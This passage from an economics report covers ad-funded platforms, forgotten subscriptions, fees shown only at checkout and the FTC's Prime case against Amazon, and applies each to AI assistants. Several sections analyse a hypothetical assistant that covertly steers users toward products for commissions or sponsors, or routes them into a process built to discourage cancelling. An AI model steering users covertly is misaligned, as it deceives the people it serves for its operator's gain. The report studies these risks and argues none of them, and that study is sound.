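A naive user applies the same formula with too low a value for *φ*<sub>0</sub>. Suppose the product suits half of all users, and its ad appeals to 60% of the users the product suits and 40% of the others. A sophisticated user's estimate of the chance that the product suits them becomes 60% after an appealing ad and 40% after an unappealing one, which average to the original 50%. A naive user who thinks the ad appeals to only 20% of the people the product doesn't suit reaches 75% after an appealing ad and 33% after an unappealing one, an average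 of 54%.

To see how this affects prices, suppose the first unit of a product is worth $100 to a user it suits and nothing to one it doesn't, and each further unit is worth $1 less. The number of units a user buys is then 100 times the probability she assigns to the product suiting her, minus the price in dollars. If each unit costs $10 to make, the seller's most profitable price without ads is $30, and everyone buys 20 units.

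Advertising to sophisticated users wouldn't earn this seller anything. They would buy 30 units after an appealing ad and 10 after an unappealing one, so average sales would stay at 20. The users would make better choices, though. Naive users buy more on average. If half of all users are naive and see the ad, the seller's best price rises to about $31.

| User | Price | Average benefit after paying |
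|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with no ads | $30 | $200 |
| Sophisticated user who sees the ad | $30 | $250 |
| Naive user who sees the ad | $31 | $162 |
| Sophisticated user who avoids the ad | $31 | $180 |

The same ad that would give a sophisticated user an extra $50 leaves a naive user $38 worse off, mostly because she buys too much of a product that may not suit her. Sophisticated users who avoid the ad lose $20 because demand from naive users has pushed up the price. The seller's profit rises by about $43 per user, and the platform can collect this increase by charging for the ad.

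The loss to sophisticated users depends on everyone paying the same price. Acemoglu and colleagues find that a seller who could identify sophisticated users almost perfectly would charge them less, so they would avoid the loss, but naive users would pay even more. An assistant that helped sellers tell the two groups apart could have this effect.

### Why adding a paid plan can make things worse

In a model by Acemoglu and colleagues, naive users overestimate how useful ads are, so they put up with more of them. In the simplest version, the platform must choose between a subscription and an ad-funded service. If it chooses ads, it shows so many that sophisticated users leave and naive users are almost ready to leave too. Both groups are then worse off than if the platform didn't exist. This result depends on the platform taking all the value of its entertainment. An AI assistant that left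 users with much of the benefit of its help could still be worth having.

A platform that can offer both a subscription and an ad-supported plan can leave users worse off than one that must choose, even though anyone who dislikes ads could pay to avoid them. Suppose a platform has 60 sophisticated users and 40 naive ones, and can collect a $10 subscription from anyone or $18 in advertising revenue from each naive user. If it has to choose one plan, subscriptions bring in $1,000 and ads only $720, so it sells subscriptions. This protects naive users from misleading ads, which the platform could run only by giving up the sophisticated users' fees. If it can offer both plans, it collects $600 from sophisticated subscribers and $720 from ads, or $1,320 in total. Naive users then see misleading ads, and everybody pays more for the advertised product.

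OpenAI already offers both ad-supported plans and more expensive ad-free ones. People may choose a free plan because they have little money or rarely use the service, so these offerings don't show that OpenAI is separating naive users from sophisticated ones. Acemoglu and colleagues find that offering two plans doesn't mislead anyone if users differ only in what they will pay to avoid ads. The harm depends on whether people on the ad-supported plan misjudge the advertised products.

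### Competition between platforms and a tax on ads

Competition between sellers of identical products would normally push the price down to cost, which was $10 in the example. Ads weaken this pressure because a user who has seen an appealing ad for one of the products will pay extra for it. In some cases, two competing sellers with ads charge more than a single seller without them.

In the model, competition between platforms helps if ads seldom identify a good match, because platforms then drop both ads and subscription fees. If ads are more informative, the fees still fall to zero but the ads stay. A platform can't easily attract naive users by showing fewer ads, because these users think the ads are helping them. Competition prevents the heaviest advertising, but each platform still designs its ads to be as persuasive as possible to naive users. If the same holds for AI assistants, competition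 might reduce the number of sponsored recommendations without making them less misleading.

Acemoglu and colleagues also examine a flat tax on advertising revenue, which improves users' welfare only if the rate is high enough. In the example, a 30% tax would leave the platform with $12.60 in advertising revenue per naive user, still more than the $10 subscription. A 50% tax would leave it with only $9, so it would earn more by selling subscriptions to everyone. The platform would switch at about 44%, but the example's figures are invented, and Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate a rate for real markets. A more precise scheme taxes only ads above a certain level and adds subsidies for the seller and the platform. Offering naive users a plan with fewer ads wouldn't work, because they would choose the plan with more.

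A tax on advertising revenue would not cover an assistant that favours its operator's own products. The model also fits some assistants better than others. Acemoglu and colleagues say it suits pure search services less well, where people mainly want an answer and cannot choose a plan. AI assistants offer a choice of plans, but people often use them like a search engine.

### Ads and subscriptions over time

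Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, study services such as ChatGPT directly. For each query from a user who hasn't subscribed, the operator decides whether to include an ad. Good experiences without ads make the user more likely to stay and eventually subscribe, while repeated ads drive some users away. The operator should show an ad if

$$R\,P + \beta\,(W_{ad} - W_{free}) \ge 0$$

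where *R* is the revenue from the ad if the user engages with the response, *P* the chance that she does, and *β* the weight the operator gives to the future. *W*<sub>ad</sub> and *W*<sub>free</sub> are the user's expected future value to the operator after a response with an ad and one without. An ad expected to bring in 5 cents isn't worth showing if it reduces the user's discounted future value by 8 cents.

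In simulations of eight sets of market conditions, the best policy earned two to nine times as much as showing ads all the time. It gave non-subscribers ad-free responses 64% to 93% of the time. These figures illustrate the trade-off but don't predict what a real operator would do, because the researchers chose the values that govern users' behaviour.

Zhang and colleagues also show that, for a user with a given history, better rivals make ads less attractive to an operator. In their simulations, 84% of responses were ad-free with stronger rivals and 86% with weaker ones, which suggests that the overall effect on what users see could be small.

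Operators hold back in this model because users react to ads they can see. The model doesn't cover covert steering, but its formula suggests that if a user mistook a steered answer for an ordinary one, *W*<sub>ad</sub> would about equal *W*<sub>free</sub>, and the operator would do best to accept the payment every time.

### Would an operator protect its reputation?

The strongest reply is that an operator with regular users has too much to lose from giving bad advice. A broker who sells one mortgage to each customer might risk it, but an assistant may advise the same person every day for years. Kellogg Insight's *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers*, an account of Inderst and Ottaviani's research, lists repeat business and word of mouth among the concerns that influence brokers. In one version of Inderst and Ottaviani's commissions model, an adviser who recommends an unsuitable product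 loses all future commissions. The present value of those commissions then replaces *w* in the cutoff formula, so an adviser who expects to earn more later is harder to sway today.

In the earlier example, an operator on a 4% commission earns an extra $4 by steering a user to a product that costs $100 more. Suppose the user is a subscriber who brings in $5 a month after costs, and that departures and discounting together make each month worth 5% less than the one before. Her subscription is then worth $5 / 0.05, or $100, to the operator. Suppose also that half of the users who learn that the advice was poor will leave.

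| Chance that the user learns | Expected loss of future revenue | Gain from steering after this loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $50 | −$46 |
| 20% | $10 | −$6 |
| 8% | $4 | $0 |
| 2% | $1 | $3 |

In this example, reputation is a good deterrent to steering if users usually find out, but steering is profitable if fewer than 8% do. The break-even point depends on how valuable the user is. On the same assumptions, a free user who brings in $1 a year would be worth less than $2, so the operator would gain from steering her even if she were certain to find out and leave. An operator may therefore have more reason to treat subscribers well than to treat free users well.

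A user learns that advice was poor only if she discovers that something else would have suited her better. In Inderst and Ottaviani's reputation model, everyone can see after each sale whether the product was suitable. That assumption is reasonable for headphones that hurt her ears, but much less so for an insurance policy she never claims on or a good laptop that cost $100 too much.

Even when a user can see that a recommendation was bad, she may not be able to tell whether the assistant was steering her, because honest advice also fails sometimes. Suppose an honest assistant recommends a disappointing product 10% of the time and a steered one does so 15% of the time. After ten purchases, she can expect 1 disappointment from the honest assistant and 1.5 from the steered one. By a standard statistical calculation, she would need about 250 purchases to tell them apart with reasonable confidence.

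Acemoglu and colleagues add learning to their model by letting naive users become sophisticated when an appealing ad leads to a worthless purchase. If all new users are naive, the share of sophisticated users settles at

$$\frac{k}{k+\mu}$$

where *k* is the rate at which naive users have such an experience and *μ* is the rate at which users leave and newcomers replace them. With 10% of users replaced each month and 5% of naive users learning, a third of users end up sophisticated. If steering is so hard to recognise that only 0.5% learn each month, the share is about 5%. Learning makes ads less profitable in the model but doesn't stop them when turnover is high. As evidence of high turnover, the paper cites data showing that only about 5% to 8% of people still use a typical app 30 days after installing it. Popular AI assistants may keep their users much longer, which would give people more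 time to learn.

Users could also learn about the steering from researchers who combine results from thousands of purchases, or from an employee who reveals the payments. If exposure drove away a fifth of the subscribers in the example, it would cost the operator $20 per subscriber. A 20% yearly chance of exposure would then cancel out the $4 gained from steering each subscriber once a year. But an operator that steered each subscriber ten times a year would gain $40 per subscriber, so even certain exposure wouldn't deter it unless many more users left or it also faced a large fine.

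## Field data on what sellers earn from inattention

The payoffs in the examples so far are invented. Payoffs in real markets are hard to measure because sales records show what customers paid, but not what they would have paid if they had been attentive. For example, someone who has paid for a streaming service for two years may love it or have forgotten it exists.

### Forgotten subscriptions

Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, distinguished people who keep a subscription on purpose from those who keep it through inattention by looking at what happens when a bank card expires or goes missing. The company usually needs the new card's details, so the subscription ends if the customer does nothing. If people were keeping the service on purpose, most would enter the new details and cancellations would hardly rise.

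The researchers studied ten popular services, in areas such as entertainment, security, retail goods and newspapers, using records from a large American payment card network between August 2017 and December 2021. Their sample has 635,021 pairings of a card account with a service, all with a new card arriving 6, 12 or 18 months after sign-up. A service lost about 2% of its original subscribers in an ordinary month, but about 8% in each of the two months around a card replacement. Few people are likely to tire of a service in the same month their card expires, so the jump suggests that many had been paying for something they no longer wanted. Subscribers moving the payment to another card probably doesn't explain the jump, because spending on groceries and petrol returned fully to its old level on the new cards.

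To estimate the revenue effect of the jump, Einav and colleagues built a model in which subscribers cancel an unwanted service only in months when they pay attention to it. The model fit the data best when subscribers paid attention in 18% of months on average. The researchers then simulated ten years of payments and compared them with payments from fully attentive subscribers. Inattention raised revenue by 87% on average, so a typical service would get nearly half its income from months after attentive subscribers would have cancelled. The increase ranged from 14% to 230% across services. At the most affected service, subscribers stayed for 14.2 months instead of 3.9.

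A second model, in which people notice the charge but find cancelling a nuisance, fits the data about as well and gives an average increase of 120%. Einav and colleagues think inattention probably matters more, but they can't separate the two causes with card data.

Both estimates treat anyone who cancels as lost for good. About 20% of accounts that lapsed for two months or more came back during the 25 months of observation, so the true effect may be smaller. It could also be larger, because some companies can update card details automatically, so their subscribers never face a decision. Allowing for this raised the estimate.

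Inertia was stronger among the 1.4% of cardholders who had taken a cash advance, an expensive way to borrow. This fits the cross-subsidy in the economic models, where the least careful customers pay the most. But the study can't show whether anyone else received a lower price in return, because it holds prices fixed. It also includes only people who had already subscribed, so it leaves out anyone who didn't subscribe because they expected to forget.

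### People who know they will forget

*Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia* (Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain, 2026) studies how many people turn down a trial offer because it renews automatically. Between May and August 2018, a large European newspaper showed a randomly chosen trial offer to each of about 1.4 million readers who reached its paywall. Some trials became paid subscriptions unless the reader cancelled, while others ended unless the reader chose to continue. The trials lasted two or four weeks and cost either nothing or €0.99. After any of the trials, a subscription cost €19.99 a month for two months and then €34.99 a month. The researchers followed subscriptions until April 2020.

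| Outcome | Automatic renewal compared with automatic cancellation |
|---|---|
| Readers who subscribed during the trial period | 35% fewer |
| Time subscribed in the first months after the trial | 20% to 38% more |
| Readers who subscribed at any point | 23% fewer |
| Total revenue per reader | About 2.5 cents more, not statistically significant by month 16 |

About 22 in every 10,000 readers offered automatic renewal subscribed during the trial period, compared with 34 in every 10,000 readers not offered it. The researchers roughly estimate that raising the price of the trial by €4 would have deterred as many people.

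The readers who accepted automatic renewal behaved much like the subscribers in the card data. In any month, someone who no longer wanted the newspaper had about an 85% chance of failing to cancel. Among readers still subscribed after the two-week €0.99 trial, 49% of those on automatic renewal visited the site in the next two weeks, compared with 91% of those who had actively renewed. These groups were small, with 85 and 75 readers.

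Miller and colleagues also used the two kinds of offer to estimate how many readers were naive. A naive reader expects to cancel on time, so she is equally likely to accept either offer, and then stays too long. A sophisticated reader who tends to forget turns down automatic renewal unless the trial is worth the risk. In the researchers' main model, 46% of readers were prone to forget, and only 8% of these were naive.

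That 8% is much less certain than the 35% fall in sign-ups. It rises to 17% with a different group of subscribers in the model, and the main model assumes people foresee their forgetting either perfectly or not at all. In an alternative model, people find cancelling troublesome and may partly underestimate the trouble. An estimated 77% of readers underestimate it, with a confidence interval from 13% to 80%. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that many people expect some trouble with cancelling, but weaker evidence that they know how much.

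In *Discussion*, a set of slides on the card study, Strulov-Shlain agreed that much of sellers' revenue comes from people who would rather not be customers. Both studies can be right, because automatic renewal attracts the people most likely to misjudge it. Miller and colleagues estimate that naive readers were up to five times as common among those who accepted automatic renewal as among all readers. Naivety will therefore be more common in a study of existing subscribers than in a study of everyone who saw the offer.

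The extra months that forgetful subscribers paid for roughly made up for the sign-ups the newspaper lost. Miller and colleagues suggest that automatic cancellation may serve a company better in the long run because it brings in more subscribers. But their revenue figures don't show that automatic renewal lost money, and a manager judged on the first year's income would have chosen it.

The newspaper also explained its renewal and cancellation terms before sign-up, so readers only had to predict their own behaviour. Fewer people could protect themselves if a company signed them up without clear consent, as the US Federal Trade Commission alleged Amazon did with Prime.

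### Renewing an AI assistant

Paid AI assistants commonly renew every month until the user cancels, but neither study included one. Sellers' gains in the card data vary too widely for the average to be a safe guess for an assistant, and with only ten services, Einav and colleagues could not work out why some gained so much more than others. Someone who uses an assistant every day is probably paying for something they want. Payments for forgotten subscriptions are more likely to come from people who subscribed for a thesis or a job search and then stopped using the assistant.

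Months when a subscriber has forgotten to cancel may raise an AI operator's profit by a larger percentage than its revenue, because an unused account costs almost nothing to run. A subscriber who pays $20 a month for ten months and costs $10 a month to serve yields a profit of $100. If she then forgets to cancel for five months, revenue rises by half, from $200 to $300, but profit nearly doubles, to almost $200.

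The deterrent that Miller and colleagues found may also be weaker for assistants with a free plan. A user who doubts she will remember to cancel a paid plan can stay on the free one, where the operator may still earn money by showing her ads. The newspaper had a similar source of income, since people who refused a subscription could keep reading its free articles, which carried ads.

An operator could avoid deterring sophisticated users if it offered automatic renewal only to naive ones. Miller and colleagues used readers' earlier browsing to predict how much they valued the newspaper and whether they were naive, and then simulated which offer would be best for the newspaper. The best offer depended mainly on how much the reader valued the newspaper, and predicted naivety added little. Naivety might matter more to an AI operator that could predict it more accurately from what people tell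 their assistants about missed deadlines and unpaid bills.

### Fees that appear at checkout

Fees revealed late in a purchase work on people who are actively shopping. In *Price Salience and Product Choice* (2020), Blake, Moshary and colleagues studied an experiment at StubHub, a ticket resale website. For about ten days in August 2015, StubHub showed half of its American visitors the full price from the start. The other half saw the fee of about 15% only at checkout, where a $100 ticket would become a $115 ticket.

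Visitors who saw the fee late spent almost 21% more overall than visitors who saw the full price all along. They were 19% more likely to select a ticket, but many gave up when the fee appeared. Only 19% of those who reached the final page bought a ticket, compared with 33% in the other group. Because so many more reached that page, the share of all visitors who bought was still 14% higher. Buyers also spent about 5% more each, partly because they chose better seats.

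Experience with the site helped buyers only a little. Among people who had visited at least ten times, showing fees only at checkout still raised spending by 15%. Frequent visitors may differ in other ways, but Blake and colleagues could test the effect of experience again when StubHub moved the whole site to checkout fees. Over the next three months, buyers who had already seen a fee added at checkout spent as much as buyers who were new to it. Gabaix and Laibson's model allows for buyers who learn to avoid a charge, but knowing that StubHub adds a fee doesn't make its listings much easier to compare. Visitors in the group shown fees at checkout were twice as likely to look at three or more tickets, perhaps because going to checkout was easier than calculating the full price themselves.

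A weakness of this experiment is that both groups bought from the same stock, so one visitor's purchase could leave less for another. An earlier StubHub test avoided this by assigning each event a single kind of pricing. It covered 99 Major League Soccer matches, and people were about 13% less likely to buy when they saw full prices. With so few matches, the result is less certain, and it narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

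StubHub's buyers couldn't avoid its fee, so it resembles the hidden charge in Heidhues and colleagues' model more than a bag fee, which travellers can avoid. The company's history also fits the prediction that a seller may gain little by showing its full prices. StubHub had done so since January 2014, while Ticketmaster and others added fees at checkout, but it dropped the policy after the experiment. However, the experiment doesn't show how many customers the full prices had drawn from rivals, because everyone in it was already on StubHub.

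The evidence from online auctions is more mixed. In *A Test of the Revenue Equivalence Theorem using Field Experiments on eBay*, Hossain and Morgan ran 80 auctions of music CDs and Xbox games. They kept the minimum total price the same (at $4 in half of the auctions) but varied how it was split between the opening bid and shipping. According to Newswise, auctions with a low opening bid and expensive shipping attracted more bidders and earned more revenue.

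In *Shrouded Attributes and Information Suppression*, Brown, Hossain and Morgan (2010) then varied whether buyers could easily see the shipping charge. Raising a hidden charge increased the seller's revenue, but a seller with a low charge did better by disclosing it. Gabaix and Laibson's model likewise predicts that a seller with a low charge will disclose it when buyers are sophisticated.

eBay later began displaying shipping charges prominently. In an earlier version of *Shrouded Attributes and Information Suppression* (2006), Hossain and Morgan report that the way sellers split the price then stopped mattering, and that their average revenue seems to have gone up. StubHub's revenue fell when it showed full prices. A possible reason for the difference is that eBay's bidders set the price themselves, so they could bid more once they no longer had to allow for an unknown charge.

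An AI assistant paid by commission would share in a seller's gain from fees revealed only at checkout. If it quoted prices without fees and its users responded as StubHub's visitors did, its commissions on those sales would also rise by about 21%. The response could be weaker when an assistant recommends only one or two products. Blake and colleagues discuss an experiment by Dertwinkel-Kalt, Köster and Sutter with more than 34,000 customers of a German cinema, which hid a surcharge for 3D films until checkout. More people started to buy, but enough dropped out at checkout that sales didn't change. The cinema's customers usually had one film in mind, while StubHub's visitors were choosing among many seats.

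Users could be more exposed with an assistant that makes purchases for them than shoppers were in either experiment. A user who approved the first price and let the assistant finish the purchase would miss the page where many StubHub visitors saw the fee and gave up.

### When a law caps the fees

If competition forces sellers to use hidden revenue to lower their headline prices, a cap on hidden charges should raise those prices. In the earlier flight example, 60% of travellers were naive, the bag fee was $20 and the fare was $58. Capping the fee at $15 would cut the airline's hidden revenue from $12 to $9 a passenger, and the fare would rise to $61. Naive travellers would pay $76 in total instead of $78, so the $5 cut in the fee would save them only $2.

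The United States tried something similar with the Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure Act of 2009, which limited charges such as late-payment fees. Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues (2014) examined its effects in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, using data on 160 million credit card accounts. The law covered consumer cards but not small-business cards, so the researchers compared how costs changed on each. The comparison removes the influence of anything that affected both equally, such as a general change in interest rates.

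The limits reduced consumers' borrowing costs by 1.6% of their average balance a year, or $16 on a balance of $1,000. For people with credit scores below 660, the saving on the same balance was more than $53. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that banks made up the loss by charging more interest or lending less, and they estimated the total saving at $11.9 billion a year.

This is evidence against full pass-through, at least in the credit card market. If banks had been using fee income to keep interest rates low, rates should have risen when that income fell. In a March 2014 draft, Agarwal and colleagues link the result to limited competition and to fees that customers barely notice. The outcome resembles the price-floor model, in which sellers keep their hidden revenue, but the obstacle to lower prices was clearly different because credit card interest rates were far above zero.

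The comparison would miss an increase that banks applied to both consumer and small-business cards. Agarwal and colleagues also caution that they can't test longer-run effects on investment or industry structure.

The same law required card statements to show how much interest a customer would save by paying off the balance in 36 months. This disclosure raised the share of account holders making the suggested payment by only 0.5 percentage points, from 5.7%, and had no detectable effect on overall payments. Limiting the charge helped customers far more than the disclosure did.

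For AI subscriptions, a comparable rule might require users to confirm every six months that they want to continue. Einav and colleagues estimate that this would remove 45% of the extra revenue from inattention if prices and sign-ups stayed the same. Whether prices stayed the same would depend on competition. In the earlier example of ten subscribers, competition had cut the monthly fee to $5 because people paid for as many forgotten months as used ones. If a rule halved the forgotten months, the operator would have to charge $6.67 a month to cover its costs. Forgetful subscribers would then pay about $13 each instead of $15, and punctual ones $6.67 instead of $5. An operator that had kept the revenue from forgotten months as profit could absorb the loss without raising its fee, as the credit card companies appear to have done.

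## What enforcement against negative-option billing shows

Payment records can show how much a seller earns from forgotten subscriptions, but not whether anyone at the company intended it. Lawsuits can provide better evidence of intent, because investigators can demand emails, memos and the results of internal tests. One of the fullest public records comes from the case that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, brought against Amazon over its Prime membership.

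### What the law asks of sellers

Congress passed the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) in 2010. It covers anything a company sells online through a negative option, including free trials that turn into paid plans and subscriptions that renew until the customer cancels. Jones Day's *FTC Revives Click-to-Cancel Rule*, a law firm's guide, sets out what a seller must do:

- disclose all material terms clearly and conspicuously before it obtains the customer's billing information
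- get the customer's express informed consent before charging her
- give her a simple way to stop the charges

ROSCA doesn't define "material terms" or say what makes a cancellation method simple, so the parties can dispute both in court. The FTC can also rely on Section 5 of the FTC Act, a more general ban on unfair or deceptive practices.

### Joining Prime

The FTC sued Amazon in June 2023. Most of the known detail comes from the FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief* (2023), which gives only the FTC's side. Amazon called the claims "false on the facts" in a statement quoted in Vice's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Tricking Users Into Signing Up for Prime*. Prime then cost $14.99 a month or $139 a year, and its fees brought Amazon $25 billion a year.

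Most new Prime members started with a free trial that Amazon offered with another purchase. On the way to the checkout, shoppers reached a page they couldn't skip. In 2018, its large orange button read "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping", and a grey box underneath mentioned a free month of Prime. Pressing the button started a trial that would turn into a paid membership, even if the shopper then abandoned the order. To refuse, shoppers had to find a less prominent blue link saying that they did not want fast, free shipping. The monthly price and the automatic renewal appeared in small print at the bottom of the page.

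Another version of the checkout preselected free same-day delivery, which included a Prime trial. The total on the last page left out the cost of Prime. People who wanted only Prime Video, a cheaper streaming service, could end up with the full membership by pressing "Start your free trial". Unlike the forgetful readers who turned down the newspaper's renewing trial, a shopper who doesn't realise she is joining anything can't protect herself by refusing.

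### Leaving through "Iliad"

In 2016 Amazon launched an online cancellation process that it called Iliad, which the FTC takes as a reference to Homer's epic about the long Trojan War. Joining took one or two clicks. Leaving took at least six on a computer:

1. The customer found her membership page, opened a menu and chose "End Membership". This opened Iliad but didn't end anything.
2. The next page reminded her of the benefits she had used and invited her to go shopping, watch a video or listen to music. Following any of these links took her out of the process with her membership still running.
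3. If she pressed "Continue to Cancel", she saw offers of cheaper ways to pay, and had to press it again.
4. The last page let her ask for a reminder, keep the membership, pause it, let it run out on the next billing date or end it at once. The button to end it at once came last.

People who had joined through Amazon's Fire TV couldn't cancel on the device. They could contact customer service, but the FTC alleges that Amazon required its staff to encourage them to use Iliad.

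Anyone who typed "cancel membership" into Amazon's search bar received an answer under Alexa's name, with a link labelled "End Your Amazon Prime Membership". The link led to a page with a similar button, which led to Iliad. An AI assistant can therefore answer a question about cancelling accurately and still send the user into a process that discourages her from cancelling.

Leaked documents indicated that cancellations fell by 14% after Amazon introduced Iliad, according to Vice. Some customers may have stayed because they liked a discount or were reminded how much they used Prime. A more useful figure would be the share of people who entered Iliad, failed to cancel and then used no Prime services for the next 30 days. Amazon had this figure, but it is redacted in the public version of the complaint.

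### What Amazon knew

When Amazon surveyed departing members in late 2018 and early 2019 about why they were cancelling, some replied that they had never meant to join. An internal newsletter explained that customers missed the renewal terms, received no reminders and didn't check their card activity. An Amazon charge is also easy to overlook on a bill that already contains several others.

In 2018, researchers at Amazon tested clearer Prime sign-up screens on a small group of US customers. They changed the text on the orange button to "Start your 30-day FREE trial", shortened the option to decline to "No Thanks" and moved the price and renewal terms out of the small print. Subscriptions fell. The Prime team, which Amazon judged by the number of subscribers, opposed the changes. A design team, which Amazon judged partly by how many customer frustrations it removed, supported them. The Prime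 team controlled the screens and ended the project.

The design team took the dispute to a senior vice president, Russell Grandinetti, in June 2019. According to the FTC, he allowed improvements only "while not hurting signups". Amazon tried again in September 2020 and gave US shoppers a proper "No thanks" button and a visible price. Subscriptions fell again, and in December executives decided to restore the old screens.

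Sign-ups may have fallen partly because "free trial" is a less attractive label than "free shipping", even to people who understand both. The fall therefore doesn't prove that all the missing members would have joined by accident. The stronger evidence against Amazon is that its staff had identified accidental sign-ups as a problem and had a remedy ready, but executives withdrew it because of its effect on subscriber numbers.

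The complaint also includes a partial defence from Neil Lindsay, then the executive in charge of Prime, who reportedly told designers that people who joined unknowingly would see what a great programme it was and stay. Some probably did, but members can't decide whether the service is worth the money until they know they have joined. An internal memo acknowledged that unaware customers could go through several billing cycles without using any benefits.

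In 2021, Amazon executives asked for a comparison of Prime's screens with its competitors'. The FTC alleges that they wanted to know whether rivals used even worse designs. This fits the earlier models in which no seller gains by being the first to disclose, but it doesn't show that clearer screens would have driven Prime members to a rival. Most of the members Amazon feared losing wouldn't have joined Prime or any rival service if the screens had been clearer.

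Pressure from regulators seems to have had more effect. The FTC demanded information in March 2021, and within two months Amazon had decided to change both sign-up and cancellation. It began shortening Iliad in the European Union that spring, but did not do so in the United States until about April 2023, shortly before the FTC sued.

### The ruling and the settlement

Judge John Chun decided part of the case on September 17, 2025, five days before the trial began. Amazon had argued that Prime wasn't a negative option because customers pressed a button to join. Chun held that it was, since Amazon kept charging them until they cancelled. He also found Amazon had broken ROSCA by collecting billing information before it disclosed all the material terms. On that point, he wrote, "no reasonable jury could find in favor of Amazon" (Courthouse News, *Judge deals Amazon costly defeat ahead of FTC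 trial*, 2025).

The judge left the larger questions to the jury: whether Amazon's disclosures were clear, whether customers gave informed consent, and whether cancelling was simple (Goodwin, *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships*, 2025). The evidence on cancelling was mixed. Iliad, Amazon's online cancellation process, made people confirm their decision on three pages, but they could also cancel through customer service.

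Amazon and the FTC settled on the fourth day of the trial, before the jury reached a verdict. Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, which the FTC said would cover an estimated 35 million people. The agency also released internal Amazon remarks, including ones that called driving subscriptions "a bit of a shady world" and unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer".

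In the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2025), Amazon and its co-defendants neither admit nor deny the allegations, except as the order specifically states. An Amazon spokesperson said that the company and its executives had "always followed the law", according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion Over Prime Subscriptions*.

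For ten years, Amazon must give customers a clear button for declining Prime, mention Prime on the button for joining it, and show the price and renewal terms on the sign-up page. Customers must be able to cancel through the same medium they used to join. These terms closely match changes that Amazon's own staff had proposed, which suggests that the company knew how to design clear screens before it was required to.

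The refunds depend on how little a customer used Prime. Under the original order, Amazon first repaid up to $51 to people who had used no more than three Prime benefits in any 12-month period. A revised order raised the maximum to $200 and the usage limit to 20 benefits. Amazon had paid out more than $845 million by September 2026, according to the FTC, and payments will continue through April 2027. Low use is a sensible sign that someone didn't want the membership, but it misses people who joined by accident and then received free delivery on many things they would have bought anyway.

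It is hard to say whether $2.5 billion is enough to deter a company. The settlement equals roughly three weeks of Amazon's income from all subscriptions, which Fortune (2025) put at more than $44 billion a year. A better comparison is with what Amazon earned from the people affected. The settlement comes to about $71 for each of 35 million people, or less than five months of Prime at $14.99. If they paid more than that on average for memberships they didn't want, and cost little to serve, the practice may have been profitable even after the settlement. The figures needed to check this are blacked out in the complaint.

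### The click-to-cancel rule and its replacements

The FTC wrote a more detailed rule partly because ROSCA's wording was vague. The agency's existing Negative Option Rule dates from 1973 and covers only plans in which a seller announces each shipment and sends it unless the customer objects. In October 2024 the FTC adopted what became known as the click-to-cancel rule, which extended the 1973 rule to nearly all negative options and required companies to make cancelling at least as easy as signing up.

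A federal appeals court struck down the FTC's Negative Option Rule on July 8, 2025, six days before it was due to take effect. Inside Privacy's *Eighth Circuit Vacates FTC Negative Option Rule* explains that the FTC had not published the preliminary analysis required for any rule change that would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. The court ruled only on procedure, and added that it did not endorse unfair and deceptive practices in this kind of marketing (DLA Piper, 2025).

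The FTC restarted its negative-option rulemaking in March 2026 by asking for public comments. Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding* describes the questions, several of which concern the economics of inattention. The agency asks how much people spend on subscriptions they don't use, and whether honest companies are at a competitive disadvantage. It also asks whether a company acts unfairly when it responds to a cancellation request by offering a discount instead of cancelling promptly.

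The FTC received about 100 comments by the April deadline, according to Jones Day, and as of May 2026 it hadn't yet proposed the text of a new rule. The last attempt took roughly five years from the first request for comments to the final version, so a replacement may be years away.

States and cities have moved faster. About 30 states have their own laws on automatic renewal. California's requires an annual reminder that gives the price and explains how to cancel. Mayor Zohran Mamdani announced a click-to-cancel rule for New York City in July 2026. *Mamdani announces new Click-to-Cancel rule for New York City* (Campbell, 2026) describes it as a revival of the FTC's idea. Since October 1, companies in the city have had to make subscriptions as easy to cancel as to start, according to *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1* (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026).

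British law will go further once its new subscription rules take effect. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 will require businesses to send regular reminders, offer an easy way to leave, and give customers a new chance to withdraw after a free trial turns into a paid contract. The government left these rules out when the Act's other consumer protections began in April 2025, and later postponed them until autumn 2026 at the earliest.

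### How far the cases can be trusted

Regulators choose which companies to sue, and they prefer cases with vivid evidence. The Amazon record therefore shows what one very large seller allegedly did when it could profit from customers' silence, but not how many others do the same. The FTC has brought several similar cases. In 2024 it obtained $8.5 million from Care.com, a site for finding carers, and in October 2026 it joined Utah and Nevada in suing the retailer Lens.com. *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (October 13, 2026)* summarises the allegations, still unproven, that Lens.com left mandatory fees out of advertised prices and poorly disclosed how to cancel automatic refills.

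The FTC received at least 33 complaints a day about negative options in late 2020 and more than 90 a day in 2025, the law firm Kelley Drye reports. Sellers may be behaving worse, but people may also have more subscriptions or be more willing to complain. The counts also leave out people who never notice a charge, so they don't measure how many people are paying through inattention.

The FTC's investigation also shows how easily evidence can stay hidden. In the first year after the agency's demand, Amazon handed over fewer than 9,000 documents. After Business Insider published leaked material about Prime, the FTC concluded that the company had directed it away from the employees who knew most. Regulators would depend even more on leaks and internal records to detect steering by an AI assistant, because it leaves no public trace comparable to a sign-up screen that any visitor to the site can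 see.

Settlements are also hard to interpret, because a company may settle to avoid the risk and embarrassment of a trial even if it would have won. In the Amazon case, the court ruled on the order in which the company collected billing information and disclosed its terms, but not on whether Amazon had tricked people. A jury never heard Amazon's full reply to the remarks selected for the complaint.

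### An assistant's own subscription

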